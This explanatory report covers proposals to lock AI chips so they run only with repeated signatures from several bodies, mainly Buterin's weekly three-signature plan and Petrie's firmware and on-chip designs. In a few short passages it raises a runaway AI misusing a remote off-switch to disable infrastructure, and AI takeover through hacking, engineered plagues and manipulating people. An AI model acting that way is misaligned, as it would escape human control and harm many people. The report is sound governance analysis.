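# Multi-party authorization of AI chips: proposals, cryptographic designs and trade-offs

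## How a chip could be made to need permission

Multi-party authorization of AI chips is a proposal to make the processors that train and run large AI models stop working, or slow down drastically, unless several independent bodies keep signing permission for them to run. Supporters want a way to pause AI development quickly, even in data centres that nobody has found, without giving that power to any one government or company. The best-known version, which Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in *d/acc* (2025), would require weekly signatures from three international bodies.

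Nobody has built such a system. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness. It rates off-switches inside chips as needing more research and development, and puts joint cryptographic control by several parties in the lowest class, speculative, with no prototype. But many of the parts exist. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

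### Why the proposals fasten on chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the large majority of them. Because these chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100. According to Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales*, the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

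The most advanced AI systems, called frontier AI, need many chips at once. Developers have found that a model's performance improves predictably with more training computation and data, so they have kept buying more chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade, and that training a frontier system typically takes over 100,000 H100s. Answering users' questions with the finished model also takes chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and that the company divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers.

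*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for starting AI governance with hardware: it can be detected, withheld from users and counted, and very few firms make it. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are much harder to control.

AI hardware is detectable partly because large data centers use so much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch's researchers study such sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm spreads by copying. In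 the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Hardware is also easier to measure than researchers' talent, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.

The small number of manufacturers matters most for a lock on the chip itself. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that its customers include the big technology companies that now design their own AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML makes. If a handful of designers and their governments agreed on a lock, most new AI chips would leave the factory with it. Phones and laptops could be exempt, since high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according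 to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

These advantages are limited and may not last. Satellite images cannot show what the machines in a data centre are computing, and some sites may be underground. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, and developers are learning to spread training over distant sites. Ansari adds that new locks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which is about as long as chip-making may stay concentrated enough for anyone to impose them.

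### Why silence has to mean stop

Governments already use export rules to control the sale of AI chips, but some chips still reach restricted buyers. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that over a million chips of a type Nvidia had deliberately downgraded reached China through grey markets. Export rules give governments no control over a chip once it has been diverted.

A remote "off" command works only if it reaches the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send one to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. The owners with the strongest reason to keep a chip running also control its network connection, so they can block the command. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because blocking a command does not require forging or altering it.

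Designers therefore use a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops, as when a train brakes because the driver has let go of a pedal. The chip holds an allowance of time or work, counts it down, and stops at zero unless a new permission has topped it up. Anyone who blocks messages to their own chip only prevents it from being topped up. Writers on the subject call this offline licensing, because the chip needs no live connection and the licence can reach it by any route. CNAS compares it to the renewable product keys that unlock commercial software.

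The drawback is that a cut communications line, a lost key or a disagreement among the signers stops a law-abiding hospital's chips as well as a smuggler's. Petrie proposes making each licence last for days, so that operators have time to restore communications or switch to satellite links and hand-carried storage devices. That design also needs backup copies of the signing keys, because an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently.

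### Keys, signatures and proofs

A chip must be able to tell a real permission from a forgery. It does this using a pair of mathematically related large numbers, called the private key and the public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, and the scheme is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public key. To sign a message, the signer puts the message and the private key through a formula that produces a short code, the digital signature. The chip puts the message, the signature and its stored copy of the public key through a second formula, which checks whether the signature is valid. If anyone has changed even one character of the message, the check fails. A thief who takes the chip apart finds only the public key, which can't be used to forge permissions.

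The simplest designs put the permission check in firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers might deliver as an update to chips they had already sold. An owner who could load altered firmware could remove the check, so the manufacturer signs each firmware version and the chip will not start with one whose signature fails. The chip also records the lowest version it may accept, so the owner cannot go back to older firmware that lacks the check.

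Without a safeguard, an owner could reuse a genuine licence repeatedly. The usual defence is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a new long random number, the signer includes it in the signed licence, and the chip rejects any licence without it. Under Petrie's assumptions, the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences.

A chip can also use its own private key to sign a report about itself, such as which firmware it is running. This is called attestation. The manufacturer keeps a list of the chips' public keys, so a regulator can confirm that the report came from that chip. Petrie suggests that before regulators issue new licences, they might ask for signed evidence that the owner has used up the old ones. Otherwise owners could hoard licences in case the signers stop issuing them.

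A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone could prove they know the solution to a puzzle without giving it away. Some kinds are short and quick to check, which suits a small circuit on a chip. Buterin mentions one as an optional extra, to prove that the signers had published their signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

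Several bodies can authorize a chip together with either a list of signatures or a threshold signature. With a list, each body signs the same message with its own key, and the chip, which stores all their public keys, checks each signature and counts them. Everyone can see which bodies signed and which didn't. With a threshold signature, the bodies hold shares of one private key that none of them has in full. A set minimum of them must cooperate to make one signature, which the chip checks against one public key, as it would for a single signer. This is less work for the chip, but the signature usually doesn't show who took part.

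Both methods can use a t-of-n rule, which sets how many of the signers must approve. Under 2-of-3, any two of three signers are enough, and under 3-of-3 all of them must sign. Petrie raises the idea of requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign so that a thief could not unlock anything with one stolen key. Dividing political power is a separate aim and can conflict with this one, because each additional required signature makes theft harder but also gives one more body the power to block authorization.

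### One week under the scheme

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, three signers must all agree, and a permission lasts about a week. When the allowances run low, each chip generates a nonce and passes it to an on-site server, which sends the whole batch to the signers. If the operator keeps the machines off the internet, an employee can carry the batch out as a file and email it from elsewhere.

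The signers now decide whether these chips should keep running. They might base the decision on an inspection, doubts about who owns the chips, or alarm about AI in general. If all three approve, they sign a reply for each chip containing its nonce and the amount of work it may do, and the server returns the replies.

Each chip checks the signatures and the nonce, then raises its allowance. The example licence in Petrie's firmware design grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. At 1.7 billion ticks a second, a chip uses that up in a little under seven days. Other designs might meter energy or data moved to and from memory, but cycles are easy to count and closely track running time.

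From Monday the chip works normally while the counter falls. A power cut on Wednesday would erase the unused allowance in both of Petrie's designs, so the operator needs either a stored spare licence or a fast way to reach the signers. The exchange repeats the following Sunday. If any of the three signers has not signed by the time the counter reaches zero, the chip halts, even mid-computation.

In a broadcast scheme, chips don't send requests. Once a week, the signers publish a single message allowing all chips to run for another week, and every operator downloads it. The message can't contain each chip's own nonce, so it needs another mark of freshness, such as a number that increases every week. Each chip would accept only a number higher than the last one it used. The signers don't need to know who is running which chips or where the chips are.

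### Four design choices

Proposals built from these parts can still differ greatly in their politics, depending largely on who signs. The signer could be one national regulator, a group of governments or a set of international bodies, and a group might require signatures from all its members or only some. Petrie would probably exclude chip manufacturers, because a company worried about bad publicity has a reason not to refuse its own customers.

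The signers can treat one owner differently from another only if the message they sign names particular chips. They can then cut off a smuggler's stock and leave everyone else alone, but they can also do the same to a commercial rival or an unfriendly country. Under device-independent authorization, the message names no chip and is valid for all of them, so the signers cannot keep one chip running without keeping all of them running.

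Designers also have to decide whether firmware or dedicated circuits should check the message. Firmware could be deployed sooner and might work on existing chips, but it offers less protection against an owner with laboratory equipment. Dedicated circuits are harder to defeat, but they can only be added in new generations of hardware.

Finally, the design must specify what a chip does when no signature comes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) allows for either an automatic shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its budget. Ansari describes a design from the American research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance. A slowdown is gentler than a shutdown on an operator whose renewal is merely late, but 1 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would still equal about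 17,000 H100s. If every signer must take part, a signer that does nothing triggers the shutdown or slowdown just as one that refuses does.

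## Buterin's proposal: weekly signatures from three international bodies

In February 2024, before Buterin's essay, Sastry and colleagues described a version of multi-party authorization for AI chips. They listed it among a dozen ways policymakers could use computing power to govern AI, but called it speculative and said perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it. Under their scheme, chips would need permission for each large job, whereas Buterin's would require it once a week, whatever the chips were computing.

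### Permission for each training run

Under the 2024 plan, a developer who wants to train a large model first tells a group of outside parties what the run will involve. The group could include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The chips begin processing only if every member has digitally signed that particular workload, so any member can veto the run by withholding a signature. Risky uses of a finished model could need the same approval.

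The members can't judge a run they know nothing about, but developers treat many of the details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues conclude that the rules would have to very carefully limit what developers disclose. They also suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs about planned runs.

They cite permissive action links, the coded locks inside nuclear weapons, as a precedent, and describe them as requiring several authorized people to unlock a weapon. That requirement comes from a separate procedure, the two-person rule. The lock itself prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code, which the troops who look after the weapon normally don't have. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American weapons deployed with NATO forces in Europe, so that nobody there could use one without a decision from Washington. The locks do show that engineers can protect a device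 from the people who physically hold it, which a chip lock must also do. But they are a poor precedent for dividing control among independent bodies, because their purpose was to keep the decision with a single authority. Warheads also don't need a new code every week to remain useful, as the chips would.

Sastry and colleagues argue that requiring everyone's agreement stops a lone developer from imposing a huge risk on the rest of the world, but also gives each veto-holder enormous power over technical progress. Past efforts to give many groups a veto have blocked useful projects, including some that would have served the purpose of the vetoes. Because unanimity makes a run easier to block than to approve, the case for it depends on whether allowing a dangerous run would do more harm than blocking a useful one.

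Buterin's proposal still requires every signer to approve, but the signers don't review individual runs. They therefore need no information about anyone's work, which removes the secrecy problem. However, because a single refusal stops every locked chip in the world, they can't stop one reckless project without stopping the others too.

### Liability before locks

*d/acc* is named after Buterin's programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to central authorities. The criticism he found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety, who said his programme might succeed over half a century, but human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) three years after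 that. They argued that someone would therefore also have to slow the dangerous technology. So Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and such systems might be only five years away.

Buterin was generally wary of regulation, partly because rules go out of date. California's SB 1047, the main American proposal of 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. In newer models, costs were also shifting from training to answering questions. He also worried about military AI, because he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety rules.

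Buterin's first choice is liability, under which anyone who causes legally actionable damage with AI can be sued. This needs no technical threshold. He would put most of the responsibility on users, because they decide what an AI system does. Fear of lawsuits would lead them to prefer tools that keep responding to a person over systems that act for themselves. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that develop and offer the systems liable. Less conventionally, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a disaster, which would give power companies and laboratories a strong reason to secure their computers.

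Buterin acknowledges that liability doesn't reach militaries. Courts also award damages after the harm, which is little use if people have permanently lost control of AI. He says he would support the hardware pause if someone convinced him that liability was too weak.

### Three signatures a week

In that case he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Registering chips and checking their location could help enforce a pause, but he calls the signed lock a more advanced approach.

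Manufacturers would add a small trusted chip to industrial AI hardware but not to consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an authorization each week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not keep some of the hardware running and shut down the rest.

Buterin doesn't name the three bodies or say who would appoint their key-holders. He also doesn't set a test for starting a pause or a procedure for ending one, although any single body can start a pause by not signing and all three must agree to end it. The choice of international bodies also fits poorly with the rest of *d/acc*, where he argues that central institutions are often the source of a danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.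 Requiring all three signatures prevents one body from recklessly keeping the chips running, but it also lets one body foolishly stop them.

Buterin argues that if a nearly superintelligent AI begins to do things that risk catastrophe, people will want to slow down, and they can do so quickly only if someone has already prepared a way. Until then, he says, the lock would do developers little harm, which is true as long as the scheme works as intended. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and sometimes endangering lives. Under a 3-of-3 rule, an attacker could do this by keeping just one body from signing.

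Buterin also expects computing power to remain a good target as AI changes. Through several generations of AI, quality has depended heavily on the available hardware, especially when an approach is new. He thinks that cutting computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. The lock would avoid the weakness he sees in SB 1047, because it stops chips from running finished models, however cheaply they were trained, as well as from training new ones. But the people trying to stop the runaway AI would also lose most of their own AI tools, and elsewhere in the essay Buterin counts on AI to help develop defences faster.

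Buterin sees safeguards in the scheme's limits. By aiming for 90 to 99 percent instead of 100 percent, its organizers could leave laptops out and wouldn't have to coerce small countries. He adds that the nuisance of getting online every week would create strong pressure against extending the lock to consumer devices. This last point is weak because phones and home computers are online most of the time and fetch updates without their owners noticing. A weekly signature would inconvenience those owners less than the operators of a data centre that keeps its machines offline for security.

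Buterin proposes the all-or-nothing message to prevent military exemptions. Officials can write exceptions into a law that shuts down data centres, and he expects armed forces to get them. If the locks accept only a universal message, the signers cannot make exceptions, and inspectors could check machines at random for the lock. But a government could still exempt its armed forces by ordering chips without locks for them, and inspectors would discover this only if that government let them into its military data centres.

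### One rule for rivals

Buterin thinks export controls, the usual form of hardware regulation, rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. He also rejects the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to race to a decisive lead in AI and then more or less force China to sign a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of a single dominant power. If people have to accept limits, he would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of negotiating.

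Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would sign because it would have little choice. Buterin's proposal requires rivals to agree before either can force the other, and he says the world is becoming less cooperative. Equal treatment may help, because no government would have to give a rival the power to switch off its chips while the rival's own kept running. But the country with the most locked chips would lose the most in a pause, and a country with many older, unlocked chips would gain ground.

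### How large the cut would be

If the signers withhold the weekly message, all locked chips stop and only hardware without the lock keeps running. The signers therefore cannot set the cut in computing power at 90 percent. Its size depends on how much of the world's AI hardware carries the lock when the pause begins.

Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates how fast new hardware arrives: the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Suppose that this continues, that every AI chip sold after a certain date has a lock, and that nobody retires an older chip or adds a lock to it. When sales have grown at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. The unlocked chips are then a fixed amount inside a total that doubles every nine months, and after t months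 their share is

2^(−t/9).

The share falls to 10 percent after about 30 months and to 1 percent after about 60. The true wait might be slightly shorter, because sales grew even faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, so there are fewer older chips than the formula assumes. Retiring old chips would also shorten it, although owners would have a new reason to keep unlocked chips running, and buyers who expected the rule might stock up. If growth slowed to one doubling every 18 months, both waits would double.

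The result is more sensitive to gaps in coverage. If 5 percent of new computing power escaped the lock, the 90 percent cut would take 38 months instead of 30, and the 99 percent cut would be impossible because the unlocked share could not fall below 5 percent. So the upper end of Buterin's range requires almost every AI chip maker to take part, including Huawei and any other company that designs chips in China.

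Manufacturers also have to develop the lock first, which Ansari estimates would take 18 months to four years. The locked chips would then need another 30 months to spread, so a project that began in December 2026 could deliver a 90 percent cut between late 2030 and mid-2033 at the earliest. Buterin was writing in January 2025 about AI that might be five years away, so on these figures the cut would come too late for the case that prompted his proposal. A firmware check like Petrie's could avoid much of the wait but would give weaker protection.

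After 60 months, a 99 percent cut would still leave running the entire stock of chips that existed when the first locked ones went on sale. If locks had begun at the end of 2025, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had then would all still be working. A pause would return the world to an earlier amount of hardware, but developers would keep what they had since learned about using it.

### What better algorithms would give back

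Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. As these gains accumulate, they could undo a pause. Effective computing power, as a percentage of its level just before the pause, is the fraction of hardware still running multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the pause began.

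| Cut in hardware | Effective computing power after one year | After two years | Time to return to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 60 percent | 360 percent | about 1.3 years |
| 99 percent | 6 percent | 36 percent | about 2.6 years |

At that pace, two years into a pause that cut computing power by 90 percent, developers would have greater effective computing power than when the pause began. Only the 99 percent cut would keep it below the starting level for the full length of the pause Buterin has in mind.

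Ending the pause would create a further problem, which critics of AI pauses call a compute overhang. Suppose that during a two-year pause, algorithms kept improving sixfold a year and factories kept adding chips, so that the installed hardware grew 2.5-fold a year. By the end, algorithms would be 36 times as efficient and there would be 6.25 times as much hardware. When the signatures resumed, developers would have 225 times the effective computing power they started with, the same as without a pause, but the increase would arrive all at once. Society would have had two more years to prepare, which is Buterin's aim, but nobody would have had practice with the intermediate systems.

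Both trends would probably slow, however. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't run, and researchers need chips to find better algorithms because they test many ideas at small scale and try the survivors at larger scale. Sastry and colleagues note that computing power is arguably a significant driver of algorithmic progress for this reason. AI systems now do part of the research, and they run on the same chips. If a pause cut the efficiency gain from sixfold to twofold a year, efficiency gains would take 3.3 years to offset a tenfold cut in hardware and 6.6 years to offset a hundredfold cut, well beyond the one or two years Buterin asks for.

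In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a pause would slow the search for better algorithms. But he also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would complete 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. The unlocked chips left running in a pause could therefore still train models as strong as some of the leading ones of 2026, although the research before such a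 run takes many more operations than the run itself.

How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from whoever has the most capable system or from any system above a fixed level of ability. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the best ability anyone has, which has so far required more and more hardware, from a fixed level, which becomes cheaper to reach each year. In the first case, a pause that removes most of the hardware holds the leaders back, but in the second it only delays the date at which the remaining hardware is enough. Buterin's scenario, a fast contest with a runaway AI, belongs with the first case because the AI's strength depends on how much hardware it can use at that moment.

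Buterin accepts the second problem over a longer period. He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", because whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop will probably do five years later. A laptop would probably take longer than that. Sixfold annual gains would multiply to about 7,800 over five years, which would reduce a training run on 100,000 H100s to one on about 13. Those would fit in a couple of servers, and faster chips would reduce the number further. Thirteen chips are already far too few for an inspector to find from a satellite image. Buterin wants people to use the pause to build defences against the ways he thinks an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague and manipulating people.

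### Enforcement, China and rival ways to slow down

According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, a critic on X told Buterin that it was naive to propose cutting 90 to 99 percent of the world's computing power without military enforcement, which the critic thought would clearly not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every plan for dealing with strong AI is hard. He thought a hardware pause would be less hard than other pauses because countries would make the crucial decisions before the dangerous period began. By his reasoning, a country that later wanted to break the agreement couldn't do so quickly and in secret, because it would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation.

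This is a good answer for a country that has fitted the locks and then changes its mind, but it doesn't help with one that never fitted them or that kept a large stock of older chips. A country could also complete months of preparation during a pause of one or two years. The other countries would therefore still need a way to notice a factory making unlocked chips and respond to it, which is part of the enforcement problem the lock was supposed to solve.

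Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) that Buterin preferred to build an emergency "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute. Transfertop also quotes him as granting that slowing down has benefits ("slowdown gud"). According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he also wanted the debate to separate very large clusters from consumer AI hardware and to favour decentralized development.

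Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the call into a bill in March 2026. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented it as a reasonable pause to ensure the safety of humanity. The two approaches could conflict. Locked chips come to dominate the world's stock only because companies keep buying huge numbers of new ones. If a moratorium stopped that growth, the share of unlocked chips would fall only as owners replaced worn-out machines, and the pause button would take much longer to become useful.

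In the same discussion, someone objected that an American slowdown would give China the lead in a new cold war. Buterin replied, in a post quoted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, that claims about China's determination to race to superintelligence are "often overstated and not really well-backed by evidence". MEXC sides with him and cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which put American private investment in AI at $109 billion, nearly 12 times China's. That figure shows what Chinese companies could afford but is little evidence of their government's intentions. The objection is weaker against Buterin's scheme than against a purely American moratorium, because chips in both countries would stop together. But China would have to agree to fit the locks, and even a country that isn't racing has reasons to refuse a foreign body a veto over its computers.

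A milder way to slow AI would leave most services running. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that companies then move computing power from research on more capable AI to customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI) by about a year. That is the lower end of what Buterin wants from his pause, and customers would lose nothing. But unlike Buterin's signers, the auditors would have to know what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean also think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

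### Who ends up with the power

Some people object to chip controls mainly because they think the controls would spread to home computers. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten argued about this in 2026, in a discussion of chip regulation in general. One had built a home computer from cheap old server parts and feared losing that option, since today's data-centre chips will one day be affordable. Another predicted that chipmakers would design products just below any legal threshold, that developers would train AI on those, and that regulators would then widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer. Others replied that AI chips differ measurably from gaming chips, that training on graphics cards costs about ten times as much, and that the law draws workable lines in other areas that have no natural boundaries.

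The replies are persuasive for the present, but Buterin's own forecast about laptops makes them less persuasive for the 2030s. The distinction between industrial and consumer hardware protects home users only while consumer hardware is too weak to matter. The lock would also remain on a chip after resale, so someone who bought a used data-centre machine for home use would need the three bodies' signatures every week, even without a new law covering home users.

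Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the computing company Extropic, objects to slowing AI at all. Under the name Beff Jezos, he speaks for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He debated Buterin in 2026 on the a16z crypto podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. He argues, in MEXC's summary, that broad and competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. Buterin had already answered this kind of argument in *d/acc*. He wrote that where attacking is easier than defending, open competition leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or else someone poses as the protector and stays in charge permanently. According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate that he did not oppose human-level AI but that reaching it in eight years would be safer than in four.

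Verdon's objection is stronger against the weekly signatures than against slowing down in general. Three bodies that could jointly allow every large AI computer to run, or individually stop it, would hold more power over AI than any company does now. Buterin relies on the bodies' independence from one another to limit that power, but he doesn't say how to secure that independence.

Buterin has criticized other people's safety plans on similar grounds. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, cryptocurrency that it sold for about $500 million. In March 2026 he distanced himself from its political campaigns. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes his warning that big money in coordinated politics can solve problems in ways that are "both authoritarian and fragile". His example was a plan to build safeguards into AI models and biological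 synthesis machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He argued that people find ways around such safeguards, and that relying on them could lead to a ban on open-source AI or to support for one dominant company, which would make enemies of everyone else.

A lock on a chip is also a safeguard built into a device, so it could also be called authoritarian and fragile. Buterin's version favours no company or country, which at least partly answers the first objection. Whether the lock is fragile depends on the hardware, because an owner who can cheaply remove it doesn't need anyone's signature.

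## Petrie's designs for the lock on the chip

James Petrie has published the two most detailed designs for a lock that would be hard to remove. According to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he used to be a firmware engineer at Intel and now leads work on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that received Buterin's cryptocurrency in 2021. His 2024 design puts one check in a chip's firmware and might work on chips already in use. His September 2025 design builds thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of future chips.

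### A licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest lock that a manufacturer could deliver quickly. The design relies on three security features that many chips already have. Firmware verification rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and rollback protection rejects older signed versions. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to alter, so it can hold the chip's identity number and a record of the licences the chip has used.

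Each licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts up, it looks for a stored licence and checks that the file is meant for this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records the serial number in secure memory before raising its allowance, so an owner can't reuse a licence by switching the chip off and on. If the chip finds no valid licence, it displays an error and does no computing until it receives one.

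The record of used licences may run out of space. The safest place for it is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence used one fuse, a hundred fuses would last less than two years. Longer licences would make the fuses last longer, but they would also delay a pause, because chips keep running until their current licences end. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests using a new nonce at every start-up instead.

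Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, so existing chips might support licences within a year. Nvidia says the H100 has firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection implies some secure memory, although Nvidia doesn't reveal how much is free. Petrie thought a licence check would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because it doesn't need to work out what a chip is computing. O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. But Intel only has to deter customers from dodging a fee, and a government or AI company might spend far more to escape a pause than a customer would to avoid that fee.

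More than two years after Petrie's estimate, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described operating licences for chips as a proposal. His estimate covered only the engineering. The manufacturer would also have to agree to sign the new firmware, and the owners of chips already sold would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or that owners who don't could lose their warranty or their favourable treatment under export rules. This might persuade companies that buy their chips openly, but not smugglers, who have no warranty.

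The manufacturer's role also undermines dividing control among several bodies. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and only the manufacturer's signature protects it from alteration. Whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key can therefore release firmware that accepts authorization from different signers or requires no authorization. Even if three international bodies kept their own keys secure, they could still lose control to the manufacturer or to the government that regulates it. Petrie also warns that a thief or a disloyal employee could misuse the manufacturer's key.

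He also admits that the firmware lock is vulnerable to physical attack. He argues only that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He therefore proposes the firmware lock as a first stage, with a hardware lock following in two to four years. Both would use the same licences and legal process, so regulators could start with the weaker lock and keep their procedures when the stronger one arrived.

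### Thousands of small locks

In the 2025 design, Petrie replaces the single check with thousands of "security blocks", small circuits scattered across the chip. Each block independently controls a simple but essential operation. One such operation might be sending a data packet left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Another might be addition. If some of these operations stop, the chip's results are wrong.

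A block goes through the following steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls doesn't work yet.
2. The block generates a nonce of 128 random bits, using a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the chip's owner sends them to the signers.
4. If the signers approve, they sign a licence for each nonce, and the owner loads the licences onto the chip.
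5. The block checks the signature on its licence against a public key that the factory built into its wiring. If the signature is valid and the nonce is the right one, the block's allowance goes up by a set amount.
6. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops until it receives another licence.

Nobody needs to trust the owner, the network or the small processor that handles the messages, because a licence altered in transit will fail the check. Each block counts its own operations, so busy blocks use up their allowances sooner, and a single stopped block can spoil a whole computation. Owners would therefore have to renew before the busiest block reached zero, unless the signers gave busy blocks larger allowances.

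### The cost in silicon and signatures

The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of each block. Petrie cites a compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random-number generator needs only about 70 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

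Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few for each block. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found they need extra circuits to detect interference and to hide a chip's calculations from someone measuring its power use. But even if these protections made every block five times as large, 10,000 blocks would take only 2.5 percent of the chip. The main design also needs less of this protection than a payment card does, because its blocks calculate with public information.

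One of Petrie's own figures needs correcting, although his conclusion survives. The 36 trillion past licences in his estimate of the chance that a nonce repeats are for a million chips over five years, at two a day for each block. He says this assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, but it actually fits 10,000:

10⁴ blocks × 10⁶ chips × 2 a day × 1,825 days ≈ 3.65 × 10¹³ licences.

Dividing this by the 2¹²⁸ possible nonces gives his figure of 1 in 10²⁵. With 1,000 blocks it would be 1 in 10²⁶. Even the chance that any two of the 36 trillion nonces match is only about 2 in a trillion.

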